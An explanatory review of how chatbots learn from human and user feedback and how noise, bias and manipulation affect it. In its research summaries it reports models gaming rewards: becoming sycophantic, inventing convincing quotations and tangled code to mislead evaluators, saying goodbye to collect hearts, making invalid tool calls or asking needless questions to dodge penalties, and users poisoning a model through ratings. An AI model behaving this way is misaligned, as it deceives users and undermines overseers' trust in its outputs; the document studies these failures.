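# Learning from noisy or manipulated human feedback in shared human-AI systems

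## How does an AI model learn from human feedback?

Learning from human feedback means training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. The model is usually a chatbot. People rate its answers or choose between two of them, and the company that runs it adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they liked more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits this method with the success of ChatGPT.

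A chatbot is usually a shared system in which many people use and influence the same model, so one person's judgement can change what a stranger reads. People misclick, share blind spots, disagree and occasionally cheat, and all of this can end up in the training data. The central question is how much of it the data can contain before the model's answers get worse.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with loosely connected text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answered in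 two sentences and stopped. In part of that further training, the model learns to imitate good answers to questions. But nobody can write down a full rule for what makes an answer good, and people find it much easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so developers also train the model on people's judgments of answers.

### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a user asks, "Will antibiotics clear up my cold?", and the model produces two answers. Answer A explains that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics do not affect, and suggests rest. Answer B is a confident yes. The developer pays people called raters to judge answers under written guidelines. A rater reads both answers and picks A. A judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better is called a preference comparison.

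Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model released shortly before ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at once, which saved time because a single ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts.

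Raters read only a tiny share of what a chatbot will ever write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Most reward models are language models with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of words.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects rewards to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

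P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from raters' choices. Each comparison adjusts the current rewards, by a little if it fits them and by more if it contradicts them. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the rewards settle when A's is 1 higher than B's, because the 73 small corrections that widen the gap then balance the 27 large ones that narrow it. Adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing, since the formula uses only the difference between them, so a reward of 1.5 means little by itself.

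The formula is an approximation that assumes each answer has a single reward, the same for everybody. The difference in reward between A and B comes out as 1 whether every rater leans towards A with some doubt, or 73 raters are certain of A and 27 are just as certain of B.

### From a reward to a policy

In this last stage, the policy, which is the model the developer is training, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this stage and no new human judgements. The reward model replaced the raters, so every answer it scored wrongly affected the policy's training.

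For that reason developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. Far from its starting point it may produce strange text that the reward model never saw in training and scores badly wrong, or it may collapse into a few stock answers. The training objective therefore has two parts. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the policy should maximise

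expected reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy writes. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes distance cheap and lets training move the policy a long way in search of reward. (Many papers, including those on InstructGPT and DPO, multiply the penalty by β, so a large β there has the opposite meaning.)

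This objective has an exact ideal solution, which practical algorithms approximate:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ a constant

The constant rescales the results for each prompt so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose the starting model gives only Answers A and B, choosing A 20% of the time and B 80%, and that A's reward is higher by 1. The share of A rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 2, and 97% with β at 5.

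The raters are the same in every case, and 73% of them prefer A. Under weak pressure, the policy still gives the answer most of them rejected, because the starting model heavily favoured it. Under strong pressure, the preference of the other 27% almost disappears from its answers. The developer chooses how much pressure to apply, and the comparisons don't determine that choice. The exponential also magnifies mistakes. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, at β = 2 that answer's weight before rescaling is about 55 times what it should be.

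Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. If ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward. They put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and obtained a training target that contains only the policy, its starting point and the comparisons. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and takes bigger steps where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers labelled good or bad, for example by a thumbs up or down. KTO measures how far training has raised an answer's probability and compares that with an estimate of the policy's overall shift.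 It pushes good answers above this estimate and bad ones below it, but pushes less on answers already far from it in either direction. A thumbs up on an answer that training has made very unlikely therefore has little effect, which helps if the label was a mistake but hurts if it was correct and the answer was hard to learn. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, so developers can train on good-or-bad labels alone.

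Human feedback is now one of several signals used to train AI models. Lambert describes current practice as a sequence of stages, in some of which an automatic check determines the reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. AI models also make many of the preference judgements that people once made. But leading companies still treat the comparisons they collect from people as a competitive asset, and no automatic check exists for tone or tact.

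### Where the feedback comes from

Paid raters give the most deliberate judgements. Those who worked on InstructGPT had passed a screening test, followed detailed instructions, and flagged specific faults such as invented facts. But they didn't know why the user had asked the question, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread what the user wanted. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since the preferred one may just be less wrong. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale) but then train only on which answer the rater preferred.

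Lambert lists as an unsettled question whether the person who asked should also judge the answer, a question prompted by John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Someone who hopes for a particular answer may reward the model for giving it.

Ordinary users are in that position when they press a button. A thumbs up or down takes little effort, is plentiful, and comes from the person who had the problem, but it contains almost no detail. A thumbs down on Answer A could mean that the answer was too long or too blunt, or that the user wanted antibiotics. The user has no second answer to compare it with, and users who press nothing leave no record. Some chatbots occasionally provide a comparison by showing two answers and asking the user to choose. Lambert reproduces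 such a pair from ChatGPT, but the answers are so similar in content that a choice between them provides little information.

A user's follow-up message can give the reason that a rating button leaves out. "You didn't answer my question" identifies a specific fault, and "my doctor told me the opposite" gives the developer something to check. But a person or another model must first turn the message into a training signal, and either can misread it. A user who says thanks may just be polite, and one who writes nothing more may have found what they needed or given up. Lambert counts written feedback among the richer signals that developers have explored less, partly because it is more complicated to collect.

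Public votes come from sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or declare a tie. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. But the voters are self-selected and follow no common guidelines, and many will not check the facts before they vote.

### Error, bias, disagreement and manipulation

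When a user gives Answer A a thumbs down, the developer receives the prompt, the answer and a label. The same label can have very different causes.

A tired rater may click B when they meant to pick A. Errors like this are noise, because they favour no particular kind of answer. If raters misclick one time in ten, the share choosing A falls from 73% to 68%, and the difference in reward between A and B shrinks from 1 to about 0.8. A still has the higher reward, and collecting more comparisons makes this more certain.

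Extra data does not correct a systematic bias, an error that many people make in the same direction. If the user had written, "I'm sure antibiotics will clear up my cold, right?", and 60% of raters had picked B because agreement sounds helpful, the reward model would give B a lead of about 0.4. Another million comparisons from similar people would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Shapira and colleagues study this preference for agreement, and OpenAI disclosed that user feedback had helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o too sycophantic. Lambert notes that length and formatting can also sway people regardless of content.

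Raters sometimes disagree even though nobody has made an error. One may like a two-line answer about viruses, while another wants sympathy and advice on when to see a doctor. In the data, this disagreement looks much like noise. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, a figure that reflects both mistakes and real differences in taste. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as information. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

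Manipulated feedback is feedback that someone gives to change the model, regardless of what they think of the answer. For example, a person who sells a cold remedy might approve every answer that recommends it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that one user's prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could introduce false claims into a model that other people use.

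### Why one person's feedback concerns everyone

Some feedback to a chatbot affects only the user who gave it. For example, if a user asks for short answers, the service can save that preference as a line of text and add it to that user's later conversations. The user can delete the line.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute every answer. In a shared system, everyone's answers come from the same weights. Each training step adds up the corrections from a batch of feedback and applies the sum to those weights, without keeping each person's contribution separate. The developer therefore can't remove one person's contribution as easily as deleting a saved setting. The only sure ways to remove it are to return to a version of the model from before the feedback was used or to retrain without that feedback.

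Training on human feedback also changes how a model responds to prompts that nobody rated. Developers want this because a few tens of thousands of prompts could not otherwise improve a general-purpose chatbot. More than 96% of the InstructGPT training data was in English, yet the finished model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Bad lessons can spread in the same way. For example, a model that learns to give bad answers about colds can also give bad answers about flu. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user account, which limited how much of the data one person could supply.

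After an update, the cycle can start again. People judge the new model's answers, and their judgements train the next version. The cycle becomes a feedback loop when the model's answers change how people judge. For example, someone who has read and believed Answer B will later mark down Answer A.

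## Does feedback from paid raters make models behave better?

Early evidence that feedback from paid raters can improve models' behaviour came from a modest task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained language models to imitate short summaries that users had written of their own posts. The OpenAI team then hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, and used them to train the models further with RLHF.

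Raters compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after training on feedback, while a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation won 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over imitation. After a correction for length, raters still preferred that model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

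The comparison put imitation at a slight disadvantage, because the model imitated summaries that Reddit users had written casually. The team could not afford to collect as many excellent ones, so the study leaves open whether raters' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing good ones. The team also trained its raters unusually well, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, because raters in an earlier project had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

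Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the full range of tasks customers gave GPT-3. The main judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data, and they compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the model had not trained on. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

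GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers added worked examples to its prompt, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell to 71%. A version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate answers written by the raters is a better test of what training on their comparisons added, and InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The model had evidently learned more than the preferences of the forty people who trained it, though both groups came from the same suppliers.

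Training on rater feedback lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary next-token training into the last stage recovered much of the loss, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. It also hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replying that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their guidelines, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

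### When the score rises and quality falls

The summarisation team also tested how far they could train a policy against the reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with different penalties for diverging from the starting model, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even as the reward model predicted further gains. At the extreme, its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Researchers call this overoptimisation, meaning that the learned score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

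Human judges would have cost too much for a map of the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned. Policies then trained against the smaller models while the gold model measured their real progress. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted a short formula:

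gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data but don't change the shape of the curve. At half the peak distance, a policy has 85% of its maximum gain. At twice the peak distance it keeps 61% of that gain, and at 2.7 times it is no better than before training. A simpler method, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score, follows d × (a − b × d) and loses the whole gain at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this second formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

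The labels in this experiment contained no rater mistakes, because the gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one. The decline came entirely from reward models that copied the gold model imperfectly. Simple random error in the learned reward would not have caused it. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of learned score would still bring half a point of true quality. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. A fall requires another kind of error, such as high scores for strange text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

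Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. The penalty on distance made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

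Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Developers would like to know in advance how far they can train on a given set of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not study this question.

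### What raters overlook

A perfect copy of the raters' judgement would still contain their blind spots. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and distortions of the material in the request lowered it much less.

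Raters miss factual errors, and they may also care less about facts. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in the assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, yet the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The missed errors show that tone misleads people about facts. Assertiveness and overall quality scores also had a correlation of 0.68 across all answers, but that alone does not prove bias, since good answers may deserve a confident tone.

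The researchers' own checks are not a neutral standard, and the crowdworkers had less training than the raters in the summarisation study. Better guidelines and more time could narrow the gap. But for any rater paid to work through a queue of answers, checking a fact still takes longer than noticing a refusal.

### Raters beside automatic checks and AI judges

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it. But developers increasingly let a program set the reward when it can check the answer. DeepSeek did this for mathematics, code and logic, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential report on a reasoning model. It did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during long training. It used learned rewards for general questions, but only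 in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without giving better answers.

DeepSeek's results before and after that final stage give a rough idea of what preference training adds. The model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests in which an AI judge compares answers. On a mathematics competition for American school students, it rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The stage also included automatic checks, and the model had already done most of its mathematical training, so the difference in gains is weak evidence at best about the effect of preference training.

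An earlier DeepSeek model, not raters, supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. It judged each pair of answers four times, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The judging prompt followed ArenaHard's format, so some of the gain on that test may come from training to suit its way of judging.

Other developers combine human feedback with other training signals. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on another Chinese model, describes a training stage that combines fixed rules, AI feedback and a reward model built on human preferences. Apple used human preferences for helpfulness and instruction following, and rules for mathematics and visual reasoning. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) credits a new set of text prompts for this training with a rise of 1.3 to 2.0% in people's overall satisfaction. Because that figure compares two sets of prompts, it does not isolate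 the raters' contribution.

In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the stage called RLHF uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model scores every answer, so any human judgement comes from the data used to train that model.

AI judges can match paid raters on some tasks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people had no significant preference between models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback for summaries or helpful dialogue, but rated the AI-trained model more harmless. The same review describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. In a preliminary test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained on an AI judge's choices between two solutions learned to produce solutions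 the judge favored, but they did not become easier to grade correctly, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

Automatic checks have gaps too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat a checker on a simple number puzzle also cheated on harder programming problems. Replacing raters with automatic checks therefore changes which mistakes a model can exploit.

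### Effects on particular behaviours

Training on preferences readily changes style, sometimes without improving substance. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored the same for quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Reward models can also exaggerate human tastes. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the improved version 76% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model chose it only 63% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced similar biases in widely used reward models to patterns in their training data.

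Instruction following improves more clearly, at least for simple instructions. InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3, but did worse when a prompt combined several conditions. Complex constraints are still a problem for reward models. *Rufus-Air* left instruction-following prompts out of its preference stage because the reward model could not reliably check whether an answer met them. In DeepSeek's final stage, the score on a test of instructions that a program can check rose from 78.1 to 83.3, but that stage also used automatic rewards.

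Whether feedback from paid raters makes models less harmful depends on the test. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), human judges comparing answers to harmful English prompts preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time. The gap for helpfulness was smaller, at 44% to 30%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and many more when instructed to be toxic. It had learned to follow instructions, and its developers had asked raters to prioritize helpfulness during training.

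Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, looked at five behaviours separately. They took four models of up to 7 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model at the start, after it had imitated the preferred answers, and again after RLHF or DPO. The average changes over the whole process were:

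| Behaviour | Change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong actions | 31% better | Imitation, then further gains from comparisons |
| Toxic language | Almost none | Small changes that roughly cancelled |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse | Imitation |
| Revealing private details | 12% more | Comparisons |

These are relative changes. For example, the model went from agreeing with under 40% of the stereotyped statements it was shown to agreeing with over 80%. Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since the user presents each statement and asks whether the model agrees. But training the model to imitate preferred answers caused most of this increase and most of the loss of truthfulness, so the study is weaker evidence against reward models and reinforcement learning than its title suggests.

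Li and colleagues' study seems to contradict the InstructGPT results on truthfulness. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch falsehoods. Li and colleagues used the same questions in multiple-choice form, with smaller models and preference data that others had collected. Model size may partly explain the difference, because the smallest InstructGPT model was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Together, the two studies show that rater feedback does not consistently make models more or less truthful.

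### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters have the most trouble when finding an error takes more time than they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks with known correct answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

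The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, a general one based on public votes from Chatbot Arena and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each program. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study tended to check only a few simple cases.

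| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before, so they had not become lazier. But the question-answering policy invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and the programming policy wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

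In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and reported serious faults. The reward models for the reading task never received the story. The policy received only its opening, which in 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Neither could reliably tell which answer was correct, so training could reward little except persuasive argument. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Those judges, however, had other aids.

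When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, moved to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original pattern, and they did not test which of their other changes stopped accuracy from falling. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

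The criticism badly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It weakens the programming result less, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from two easy tests used in place of human judgement. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead. Those policies became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. In both teams' experiments, accuracy improved once the reward contained enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which a hurried rater often cannot supply.

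## Does feedback from ordinary users make models behave better?

The person who asked a question can sometimes judge the answer better than a paid rater. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and someone who wanted a short answer knows whether they got one. Ordinary users also far outnumber raters. But they follow no guidelines, and most never give feedback.

### Rewarding the heart button

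Meta has tested this kind of feedback on its live Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more Love reactions, the heart emoji a user can attach to a message. They first checked which reactions correlated with new users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot may both press hearts and return.

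Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%. Every other answer counted as a negative example, although a user who presses nothing may be satisfied. A reward model learned from this data to predict the probability of a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Training without paired answers seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In a side experiment on public Anthropic data, a reward model that learned from separate good and bad answers ranked pairs only 3% less accurately than one that learned from comparisons.

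The reward model also predicted how users would respond to whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting well once a policy is trained to maximize it.

The team then trained three policies from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used helpfulness and safety rewards learned from paid annotators, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on Love. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

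| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 and 1,280. The larger gain is well supported. The smaller one has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%, which may be too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although many came from the same users. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love grew, while safety violations rose with the first increase and then levelled off. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model and the safety figures from fixed sets of test prompts, so neither measures effects on live users.

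The goodbyes arose because users tend to give a heart as a closing gesture. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model picked up this correlation, and the policy then learned to say goodbye, as if that caused users to give hearts. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the version with the highest Love weight said goodbye after each of several gibberish messages. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

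### Is a more loved assistant a better one?

Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. For someone who wants company, a warmer tone may be a real improvement. When a user said their day was going badly, the answer that scored higher for Love replaced a closing question with encouragement and a list of resources. People would differ on which answer they prefer.

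For other uses, there is little reason to think that more Love reactions mean better answers. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and expected it to improve only tone or style. The model also marked down appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals a Love reaction. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

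The early correlation with returning users also does not show that a chatbot trained to collect hearts will keep more of its users, because it compares people who gave more hearts with people who gave fewer. A chatbot that ends conversations early could collect more hearts while helping less, and Han and colleagues themselves worry about the long-term effect. They suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores together, so that a goodbye in the middle of a task would not be rewarded. The live test shows that training on a button can make a chatbot more likeable, but by Meta's own scores it also made the chatbot somewhat less helpful.

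### Products retrained on live use

Meta relied less on feedback buttons to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The researchers tried to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, and used trained annotators' preferences instead. Only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up helped select training examples.

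As a final test, Meta compared each new version with the previous one on live users for a week. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in how regularly people engaged and 19.4% in how much active users engaged. The exception, version 12, left regularity flat and lowered engagement among active users by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its answers higher 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users but 43.7% of the time on internal prompts, a sign of overoptimisation. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

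Meta wanted to increase engagement, but people may spend more time with a character without being better off. The rate at which the characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which is better evidence of improved behaviour. But annotators worked on that problem separately, so the fall can't be attributed to feedback from ordinary users.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' live responses to its Composer model into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have prevented some complaints.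 Still, a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run it, so a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart.

Even this reward had loopholes. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. Composer had learned to ask more questions regardless of whether the user needed them, just as the heart reward had taught Meta's chatbot to ask fewer regardless of need.

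Cursor had earlier trained Tab, its code autocomplete model, on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

### The dispute over follow-up messages

Users often send follow-up messages, which can explain what was wrong with a response. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user retried a request with some feedback, and only 1.25% contained praise.

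Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of these complaints helps in training. They sampled 20,000 conversations with complaints from each of two public collections. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answered each original request twice, once from scratch and once taking the complaint into account. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of answers or the other. Both sets came from GPT-4o-mini, so the difference between the results should reflect the complaints and not the stronger model's skill.

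Using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but lowered it in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Mistral's score, for example, rose from 5.8 to 6.3 on MT-Bench with the WildChat complaints but fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Faulty labels could also have contributed. When the researchers checked their automatic method for finding complaints against fully annotated conversations, it correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time.

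The prompts that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers noticed users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, in some cases to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewards every praised answer would reward these answers too. Training with KTO on approval and disapproval alone gave mixed results, and it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both collections.

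Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation for such disappointing results. Without doing any training, they asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to revise answers that real users had complained about, both with and without seeing the complaint. An AI judge that could read the complaint then decided whether each revision had dealt with it. By this measure, the large model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the small model fixed 53% and 26%.

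Another AI judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For the large model, it preferred the uninformed revision 55% of the time and the informed one 33%, with the rest ties. Even when only the informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These results on real complaints are weaker than they look. The first judge checked whether a revision did what the complaint asked, which favors a model that has read the complaint. A revision that followed a mistaken complaint would also count as a fix. Human annotators checked 63 of these verdicts, and their agreement with the judge had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People also found the long revisions too hard to compare, so nobody knows which ones users would have preferred. Revisions by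 a model that had not seen the complaint may have been better in ways the complaint did not mention.

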